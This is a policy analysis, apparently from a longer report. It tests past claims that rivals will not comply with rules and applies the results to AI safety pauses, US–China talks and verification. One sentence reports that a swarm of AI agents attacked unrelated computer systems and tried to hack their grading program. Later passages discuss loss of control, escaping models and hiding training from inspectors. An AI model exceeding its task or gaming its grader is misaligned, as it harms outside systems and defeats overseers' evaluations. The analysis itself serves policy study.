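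The standard has still been useful despite the leak. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in a decade, and attributed most of the fall to automatic reporting.

### Verdicts on the three rules

The marks for bank capital cover the 1988 accord and the Basel III endgame separately, because rivals behaved differently.

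| Rule | Prediction after ten years | Prediction today | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basel accord of 1988 | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Basel III endgame | Too early | Partly right | Unsettled |
| Swedish share tax, 1984–91 | Right | Repealed | Right |
| FATCA | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The ten-year period for the 1988 accord runs to the end of 2002, when Japanese banks were still making their accounts look healthier than they were. Japan and the other main countries have since adopted stricter standards than the original 8%. American banks would not have been better off with less capital in the early 1990s, when many were losing money on property loans.

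The European Union has applied most of the endgame rules, while Britain and the United States have not. Nobody can yet say whether European banks have lost business as a result, and the final American rule may change the comparison within weeks.

Sweden gets one mark for the prediction because the tax lasted less than eight years. Foreign brokers took the business, and the government gained almost nothing after counting the lost tax on capital gains. Stamp duty gets no marks because it is far too old to have a recorded prediction from its opponents. But it shows that Sweden could have taxed shares without driving the trading to London, so the inference was right about Sweden's tax but would have been wrong if the tax had been better.

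For FATCA, the ten years run from July 2014, when the 30% charge began. Foreign banks and governments mostly complied, and the United States learned about accounts it could not otherwise have found. The United States might have designed a cheaper law, but opponents had warned about banks refusing to cooperate, and very few refused.

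## How often the claim was right, and when

Foreign banks mostly obeyed FATCA, while London brokers took the trading that Sweden taxed. How often the fourteen claims were right depends heavily on the date and on which half of the claim one tests.

| Claim about | Prediction after ten years | Prediction today | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs (1978 spray ban) | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong |
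| Chemical weapons | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
| Biological weapons | Right | Unsettled | Wrong |
| Gene-splicing pause | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Stem cell funding | Right | Rule ended | Partly right |
| Embryo editing | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Data protection (GDPR) | Too early | Partly right | Unsettled |
| Encryption | Right | Rule ended | Unsettled |
| Satellites | Right | Rule ended | Right |
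| AI chips | Too early | Partly right | Unsettled |
| Bribery | Right | Partly right | Partly right |
| Bank capital (1988 accord) | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Share-trading tax (Sweden) | Right | Rule ended | Right |
| Bank secrecy (FATCA) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The CFC row covers the American spray ban, because American companies faced that rule largely alone. The same claim about the Montreal Protocol was wrong at both dates. The bank capital row covers the 1988 accord, because the Basel III endgame is too recent to have a ten-year mark. The AI chips row combines three predictions, one wrong and two partly right. For encryption and the Swedish tax, the ten-year column shows the mark when the government dropped the rule.

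| | Right | Partly right | Wrong | No mark, or unsettled | Right, if "partly right" counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction after ten years | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 of 12 |
| Prediction today | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 of 9 |
| Inference | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 of 11 |

The fall from seven to zero exaggerates the change, because governments dropped four of the seven rules about which the prediction had been right, and those cases have no mark today. Carrying the four marks forward would give 4 right out of 13, or 8 out of 13 if "partly right" counts. A defender of the claim could fairly add that we should expect governments to repeal a rule when rivals ignore it.

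Still, rivals tended to comply eventually. Five cases have separate marks for the two dates: CFCs, chemical weapons, bribery, bank capital and bank secrecy. In the first four, compliance improved after the tenth year. In the bank secrecy case, foreign banks had largely complied with FATCA by then. Compliance did not clearly worsen in any case, though the evidence on Russia's biological weapons is too secret to tell.

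Opponents' prediction about rivals was right much more often than their inference about the rule. In the seven cases where rivals behaved as predicted for ten years, the inference was right twice, partly right twice, wrong twice and unsettled once. It was wrong in all five cases where rivals had at least partly complied by then.

The test also requires a prediction on record, but there is little record of one for the spray ban, biological weapons, the gene-splicing pause, embryo editing, satellites and the Swedish tax. Without those six, the prediction was right after ten years in four cases, partly right in one and wrong in one, which is about the same proportion as with them included. The inference does worse, because it isn't fully right in any of the eight remaining cases.

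### Why the count is not a base rate

We can't estimate a base rate, the share of all such predictions that come true, from fourteen well-known cases. They are well known because historians, economists or courts wrote a lot about them, which tends to happen when a rule works unusually well or fails expensively. Twelve of the disputes were also mainly American. Few other governments could have made a law like FATCA work, so the record probably makes compliance look easier to get than it would be for a country like Belgium.

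The table mostly leaves out proposals that were dropped because of the claim. When a minister abandons a tax because someone objects that the business will go abroad, there is no outcome to score. France's plan to tax same-day share trading, which President Macron dropped, is unusual because a record of it remains. If politicians mostly give in when the objection is strong, the rules they enact are the ones where it was weak, and the table understates how often opponents were right. If they give in to whoever lobbies hardest, the table could be biased in either direction. Finding out would mean searching parliamentary records for abandoned bills.

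The fourteen cases also influenced one another, so they amount to fewer than fourteen independent tests. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that successful bans build on earlier ones, and that the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons both drew partly on ancient prohibitions on poison. The officials who designed the chip controls could learn from the failures over encryption and satellites.

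### What earlier surveys found

Other researchers have collected cases in which people held back from a technology they had reason to want. *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas's essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, lists nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have started or considered. Maas thinks such lists are too short, because unbuilt weapons leave little record and people who come across one tend to assume it would never have worked. It is also hard to tell why projects were dropped, since governments have abandoned them because of cost or bureaucratic infighting as well as fear of the consequences.

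AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a similar list called *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. The group has investigated three cases: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering (cooling the planet on purpose). It lists eleven more as plausible but uninvestigated, including CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons.

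Geoengineering is the most interesting of these cases for the claim that rivals won't comply, because many governments could afford to do it alone. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. No country has done it. Korzekwa attributes much of this restraint to a taboo among climate scientists, which weakened after the editor of a major journal broke it. Within two years, the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold.

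Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is that nobody knows who could have captured the benefits. A country that cools the planet pays the full cost but shares the benefits with everyone, so countries may have held back out of self-interest. This objection seems serious, but it applies less to bribes or satellites, where whoever defects gains directly.

Both lists start from cases where restraint happened, so they can't show how often it fails. They are good evidence that restraint is possible, even when the temptation looks large.

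Scharre and Lamberth survey 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and rate only six as outright failures. Several others were short-lived or collapsed later. They rate the chemical and biological weapons treaties as generally successful, with exceptions, although the prediction that rivals wouldn't comply was right for both after ten years. Both judgements can be true because Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states in general held back, while opponents asked about the few states they feared most, and one of those can break a treaty that 180 other governments keep.

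### What separates right predictions from wrong ones

The best single predictor of whether the claim was right is whether the rule gave foreigners any reason to follow it. Five of the seven predictions that were right after ten years concerned national rules that left foreign competitors largely free: the stem cell limits, the encryption and satellite controls, the bribery law and the Swedish tax. For example, German law allowed Brokat to sell strong encryption, and it did. The other two predictions concerned chemical and biological weapons, where the rival governments cheated in secret or stayed out of the treaty.

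Market-access conditions are the most common way to give foreigners a reason to comply, and they have a good record. Japan accepted the 1988 capital accord because its banks risked losing business in New York and London, and FATCA's 30% charge led foreign banks to comply. But the chemical weapons treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members haven't persuaded North Korea or Egypt to join, and Clearview ignores European regulators because it has no European customers to lose. Market-access conditions work on rivals who want the business more than they want to do what the rule forbids. Rivals also sometimes hold back without such a condition, as they did with gene splicing and embryo editing.

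Having few suppliers has helped the chip controls. Only five companies dominated the satellite market too, but two of them were European, and that was enough to undo the satellite rule. FATCA, by contrast, needed banks in more than a hundred jurisdictions to cooperate, and they did. The number of suppliers matters most for export controls, because a single willing seller can undo them. For those controls, the number of capable suppliers outside the control matters more than the total.

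Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states will give it up. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly argues that chemical and biological weapons were easier to restrain because they had limited strategic value. That was true for the United States, but the Soviet Union began its great expansion of germ weapons just after the Americans decided they had no good use for such weapons. A country's own estimate of a weapon's value can therefore be a bad guide to its rival's. Bribery also counts against the explanation, because Germany banned bribes even though they were worth a lot to its exporters.

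Easy detection seems to have helped with CFC-11, since illegal production in China stopped soon after scientists measured the gas in the air. The Soviet germ programme fits the same pattern, since its treaty had no inspectors. But in Syria, inspectors knew for a decade that the government's declaration was false, and Assad still kept his hidden weapons until rebels overthrew him. Detection is also irrelevant where rivals have nothing to hide, as with the London brokers. It helps when a rival has accepted a rule and somebody can respond to a breach in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* sets the same condition for any pause in AI development between two leading countries.

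There is almost no evidence on whether paying rivals gets them to comply, because only the ozone treaty paid them on a significant scale. China agreed to close its CFC factories for $150 million, but some Chinese companies later made CFC-11 illegally. Foreign banks complied with FATCA at their own expense.

Whether the claim was right probably depended less on whether business could leave than on whether leaving got it out of the rule. Opponents themselves put more weight on how easily business can move, and Sweden's tax supports them. So do CFCs, which cost so much to ship that little production moved abroad. But money in a bank account is very easy to move, and FATCA still worked because its 30% charge applied to American investments wherever the bank was. British stamp duty has lasted for a similar reason. American stem cell scientists could have moved to Singapore, but most of those who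 stayed in the field found other money at home.

With six explanations and only fourteen cases, something was bound to fit, so these patterns are better used as questions to ask about the next regulation than as general laws. They also concern the prediction more than the inference. The inference was clearly right in two cases, satellites and the Swedish tax. In both, most of the purpose depended on keeping the business from moving, so little was left once it had moved. American companies also lost contracts because of the bribery law, but the law still made their accounts more honest.

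### Do rivals comply only because rules ask for little?

A sceptic could accept every "wrong" in the table and still not be reassured. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this argument about treaties in general in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* Governments choose which treaties to sign, so they may comply mainly because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. The paper compares this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still plays few wrong notes, perhaps because it never needed the rehearsals or because it switched to easier music.

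Downs and colleagues call this the depth of a treaty, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a while. A cut of 5% needs a threat of only two periods of punishment. But even a threat to punish forever supports a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal.

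Oil tankers are their most convincing real case. Until 1978, tankers discharged three to thirty times as much oil at sea as an international limit allowed. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can easily check. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Almost all tankers complied, although the ballast tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

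They are less convincing on the Montreal Protocol, which they describe as shallow. They cite economists who thought it mostly codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the cuts came before governments ratified it. Many companies had given up CFC sprays by then, but growth in other uses had cancelled nearly all of that gain by 1987. The members later agreed to end production altogether. The treaty had become a deep one, backed by a trade ban and a fund, so it fits their theory better than their own reading of it suggests.

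Their argument does weaken some of the marks in the table. The gene-splicing pause lasted only about seven months, and hardly anybody yet has much to gain from an edited embryo, so rivals' compliance in those cases is weak evidence of how they would respond to a rule that required a real sacrifice. CFCs and bank secrecy are better evidence, and in both cases outsiders faced a serious penalty.

In a more recent and more pessimistic review, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced the intended results. They suggest that enforcement could make environmental treaties more effective. The review covered 53 treaties, according to an interview in Nautilus. Poor results don't necessarily mean that members cheated, since a treaty that requires nothing new will have no effect even if every member complies.

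It is hard to tell whether a treaty changed any state's behaviour. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asks whether states comply because they have made a legal commitment or because of the conditions that led them to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both select willing members and constrain them. Opponents who predicted that rivals wouldn't comply are wrong if the rivals comply for any reason, including a selfish one. The reason matters more for inferring what the treaty achieved, because a treaty joined only by states that would have complied anyway adds no restraint.

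If Downs and colleagues are right, demanding rules need penalties, and the objection that rivals won't comply is strongest against a demanding rule that has none. None of this justifies dropping a rule because rivals will ignore it.

### Can inspectors look closely enough?

Penalties require someone to catch the breach, and for weapons that may be the harder problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why hostile states seldom agree not to arm, when doing so could save them a great deal of money and each could prove its good faith by letting in the other's inspectors. They argue that an inspector who can see whether a base holds banned weapons can often also see how to attack it.

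In their model, a deal can work only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the other side would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1, has a one-in-five chance of succeeding before anyone can react, and would be worth 30 if it did. The expected profit is 5 (0.2 × 30 − 1). The state also receives concessions worth 10 under the deal, and loses them if its weapon appears or if inspectors detect the programme first. If inspectors detect an unfinished programme with probability *p*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*).

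That loss reaches 5 when *p* is 0.375, so inspectors need at least a 37.5% chance of detecting the programme. But no deal is possible if any inspection with more than a 30% chance of detection would also expose the state's air defences. (These numbers ignore the discounting of future payoffs, which the full model includes.) If inspections posed no danger to the state, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could allow more inspections.

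Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections that would have revealed how far its stocks had run down. The main powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

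The third race, between the United States and the Soviet Union, also provides the best example of a way round the problem. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a factory sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

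The theory may make agreement look harder than it is. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen international nuclear arms agreements with verification requirements. Other writers think monitoring is a secondary obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be open to a deal. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) goes further, arguing that Russia and China don't want the stability the United States is trying to protect. That is too sweeping, because states with opposing aims can both want to save money, as the Soviet Union and the United States did. But it is a fair warning that better monitoring won't help if one side prefers an arms race.

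Coe and Vaynman's argument is persuasive for the weapons cases in the table. The chemical weapons treaty lets a host delay inspectors and cover secret equipment. Those provisions make cheating easier, but governments might not have signed without them. Outside the military, monitoring usually poses much less of a security risk. Scientists traced CFC-11 to eastern China using instruments in South Korea and Japan, and a bank can report a customer's account without revealing military secrets.

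## What the record suggests for AI safety rules

Opponents of AI safety rules usually name China as the rival that won't comply. In September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November, he told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

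In these reports, both men implied that a rule would slow American companies while Chinese companies carried on, but neither said that China would break a rule.

### Amodei's slowdown and the case for a pause

AI companies make a similar argument. Anthropic wrote in its paper on 2028 that democracies are well ahead and mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage. Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it.

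Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The last two reasons would count against a pause even if China promised to join one. Amodei instead suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the next one.

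The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to go further. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the Chinese government seems determined to race anyway, American companies should resume work, but as slowly as they can without losing. Lifland treats the race as something like the Stag Hunt, in which the best choice depends on what the other side does, and would test whether China will cooperate before assuming that it won't.

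The two disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Chinese models have lagged American ones by about seven months on average, so if the United States delayed alone, even one year would be enough to lose its lead. Amodei would keep the lead with strict chip controls. Lifland would rely on a deal, but deals can take a long time to negotiate. American and Soviet negotiators spent much of the 1980s on the treaty that banned medium-range missiles, and a pause as long as those talks would be many times longer than the American lead.

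### The same claim between companies

Some AI companies have written the claim into their own safety policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small.

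The argument that one company's safeguards achieve little if its rivals won't adopt them is fairly strong for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a virus from one company's model, a second model that gives the same help adds little danger. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If each badly safeguarded model has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself, one such model makes the total risk 5% and two make it 9.75%. The second model adds 4.75 percentage points, almost as much as the 5 points it would add if the first model were not a risk.

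Some evidence suggests that competitors copy caution as well as recklessness. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Amodei is not a neutral source, but the White House has also recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Congress could address the worry that American rivals won't comply by passing a law that covered all of them.

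### What China already requires

Graylin and Rosenwasser, the critics of the chip controls, correctly argue that China already regulates AI. It had binding national rules on chatbots before the United States had any. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence opinion. Hundreds of services have registered.

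Most of China's testing concerns what a model says, especially about politics, so a model could do well and still help someone attack a power grid. The government's 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that threatens the socialist system. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a model's answers have to be acceptable.

The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. An AI that builds its own successor would probably do so inside a company, so the rules don't cover the danger that worries Amodei most.

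China's measures against misuse and loss of control are mostly voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write a framework with limits for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. That September, China's standards committee published a broader framework that covers these dangers, and parts of it may become technical standards. None of this obliges a company to stop. The same was true of most American companies' policies when they began, so it would be unfair to single out China for it.

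Draft Chinese rules from October 2026 would limit exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such limits could keep a dangerous model away from foreign criminals, but they would also keep a valuable product at home, so they are weak evidence that the Chinese government is concerned about safety.

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies.

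These objections are reasonable, and a government could reject Amodei's plan and still accept a limit that applied equally to both countries. But there is no good evidence yet that China would accept such a limit. Its president, Xi Jinping, called for shared rules and technical standards in July 2026 and for coordination against AI security risks in November, but neither call amounted to an offer to slow down Chinese companies.

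The prediction that China won't regulate AI is wrong about checks on public chatbots, but it is unclear whether it is also wrong about the rules that matter for preventing a catastrophe.

### The US–China incident channel

The US and Chinese governments have at least started talking about AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to hold an official dialogue, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). The first session took place in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)).

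It isn't clear whether the November session took place. On the 24th, five days after Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen, Gilad Abiri's column in the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026) still described it as due that month. Bessent said the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. EconoTimes notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but describes no specific safety mechanism.

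A week before the summit, Bessent said the countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But public statements don't specify who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the November talks to define a "major risk", set deadlines for reporting one, and decide what should happen to a country that fails to report.

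Unofficial talks had already done some of the preparatory work. In November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese participants met in Dubai to discuss how to grade AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS (2025), a security research centre in Beijing.

### Testing and incident reporting

A rule requiring companies to test models and report accidents is most like the rules on bank capital and gene splicing. A bank with more capital is safer whatever foreign banks do, and a laboratory with better barriers protects its own neighbours. An American company that tests its models can likewise catch faults in them even if no Chinese company tests its own.

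The comparison with gene splicing fails on secrecy, because biologists had to publish to get credit, whereas AI companies keep much of their best work private. An AI accident can also spread across borders in minutes, and American tests would not stop a Chinese model from escaping and attacking American computers.

If China ignored such a rule, the United States would lose little. A company that spends a month on tests releases its model a month later, so a rival that skips them gains about a month. That seems a weak reason for the United States to skip them too, because the country that requires the tests gets most of the benefit.

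An incident channel depends much more on the other side's honesty. The Soviet government lied about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and the illegal CFC-11 never appeared in official reports. A channel is still worth having, since a government that has lost control of an AI might badly want help. But American officials shouldn't treat silence as proof that nothing has gone wrong.

### Conditions on selling in a market

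The United States could require any company that sells AI to Americans to meet its safety rules, as FATCA did for foreign banks and the GDPR did for websites. China's registration rule already applies to foreign services offered to the Chinese public, and the European Union's AI Act covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU. A rule like this doesn't put domestic companies at a disadvantage in their own market, because foreign competitors have to follow it too.

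Shutting violators out of the American market wouldn't work nearly as well on models that anyone can download. A regulator can block a Chinese company's website, but once someone has copied the weights there is no seller left to exclude. Strong encryption spread in the 1990s for the same reason. Some developers may also have no American customers to lose, as Clearview had no European ones, and a company or army that builds a dangerous model for its own use has no sales to lose.

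Foreign banks obeyed FATCA because of their American investments. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which Chinese companies want badly. But the United States already withholds most of them, so it can't threaten to withhold those. It could offer to sell more in return for safety measures that inspectors can check. That offer would be hard to make, because buyers could use the chips to catch up and Amodei opposes selling powerful chips to China.

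If a rival did not follow this sort of rule, domestic companies would lose some sales abroad, where unregulated competitors might be cheaper or quicker. The greater harm would be to safety, because Americans would still be exposed to models built by companies that had stayed out of the U.S. market.

### A slowdown by one country

The claim that rivals won't comply is strongest against a slowdown that binds only American companies. The bribery law was similar, but American companies could survive the twenty years before other countries adopted the ban. If AI becomes as powerful as Amodei and Lifland expect, a country that loses its lead might not be able to regain it.

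The renunciation of germ weapons is a more encouraging precedent but a poorer match, because the United States had no good use for the weapons it gave up and has many uses for AI.

How much a slowdown would concede to rivals depends on its length. Lifland's group modelled the waiting period Amodei proposes and the shorter one Anthropic has adopted as an experiment. The figures are median delays, and the group considers them very uncertain.

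| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The longer wait would fit inside a seven-month lead. If China ignored it, American companies would still reach the later milestone two to three and a half months ahead. But the Chinese lag has sometimes been as short as four months, in which case the two countries would reach it at about the same time. This estimate is rough because a lag in matching released models may be a poor guide to who would automate research first. It also assumes that Chinese companies would keep their present speed. Anthropic says some of them train on the outputs of American models, so they would probably slow down a little too.

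Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. So far, the company that warns most about the danger has given up very little of its lead.

Pausing alone would shrink the United States' lead over China but give it more time to make its own AI safe, which helps even if China doesn't pause. The simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that the leader can get most of the benefit of a joint pause by pausing alone, as long as it resumes before the follower catches up. A pause of a few months therefore looks defensible without China, but a pause of several years doesn't unless the risk of losing control is so high that winning the race would be nearly as bad as losing it.

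### A verified agreement

Under a joint limit with inspections, each side would slow down only if the other did. The closest precedents are the chemical weapons treaty, the American–Soviet missile treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which threatened outsiders with penalties and offered them money to join. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the risks Amodei describes are too large for democracies to manage alone. It calls for a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in AI's abilities. That timeline seems optimistic, because UN members have been trying to agree on inspections for biological weapons since the 1990s.

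The most detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using today's safe systems. Because the two countries don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were being used.

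Breaking an AI agreement would do more harm than breaking the ozone treaty did. Scientists took about five years to notice the illegal CFC-11, and the ozone layer could withstand that delay. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a side that secretly develops AI at full speed while the other pauses gains a lead equal to the time it goes undetected. If inspectors took seven months to find a secret Chinese project, the United States could lose its entire lead. A hidden project would probably be smaller and slower than an open one, so the actual loss would be less, but inspectors would still have to find it within months.

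### Why AI may be harder to restrain than weapons

*The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that chemical and germ weapons had limited strategic value. But AI could bring medicines, economic growth and better weapons, so a government that gives up some of it makes a real sacrifice.

Inspectors also have a harder job with AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is least likely when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and both the army and the economy depend on it. Inspectors then have to look almost everywhere and learn too many other secrets. AI fits this description well. The same chips can train a model to predict how proteins fold or to plan attacks, and an inspector who could examine a training run closely might also be able to steal the model.

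Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between monitoring and security in earlier arms races, though the missile treaty's factory sensor avoided it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that governments could make AI no harder to verify than nuclear weapons were, but only if they prepare. They would need a secure way to check how chips are being used without exposing the data on them, and to start building an inspection system before a treaty was in place.

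In one respect AI is easier to monitor than germs. A germ laboratory can fit inside a vaccine plant, while training the largest models takes huge data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make.

### Can limits on computing power last?

That advantage shrinks as technology improves. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 140 megawatts of electricity, including cooling, and would be very hard to hide. If new chips did twice as much work per unit of electricity every two years, the same computing power would need only 35 megawatts after four years.

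Better methods have an even larger effect. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would halve six times in four years, a 64-fold reduction. The model that once took 140 megawatts to train would take about half a megawatt (35 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.55), roughly the demand of a large office building.

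An agreement would change these trends, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Inspectors could watch the few factories that make advanced chips, and if those factories don't make better chips, cheats can't use them. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes the agreement harder to verify, which should slow the discovery of better methods. That ban would be much harder to enforce, because researchers can work out a new method with few chips and a government can hide them. The Soviet Union hid thousands of biological weapons scientists inside a civilian drug industry.

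A rule based on counting chips still has an advantage over one based on judging whether a model is dangerous, because inspectors can see chips, just as they can see the ballast tanks on oil tankers. Lifland argues similarly for capping the computing power companies use for AI research, since experts can't yet agree on how to measure a model's risk. Any such cap would have to fall every year or two, and the two governments would probably need to agree on a schedule at the start to avoid negotiating each reduction separately.
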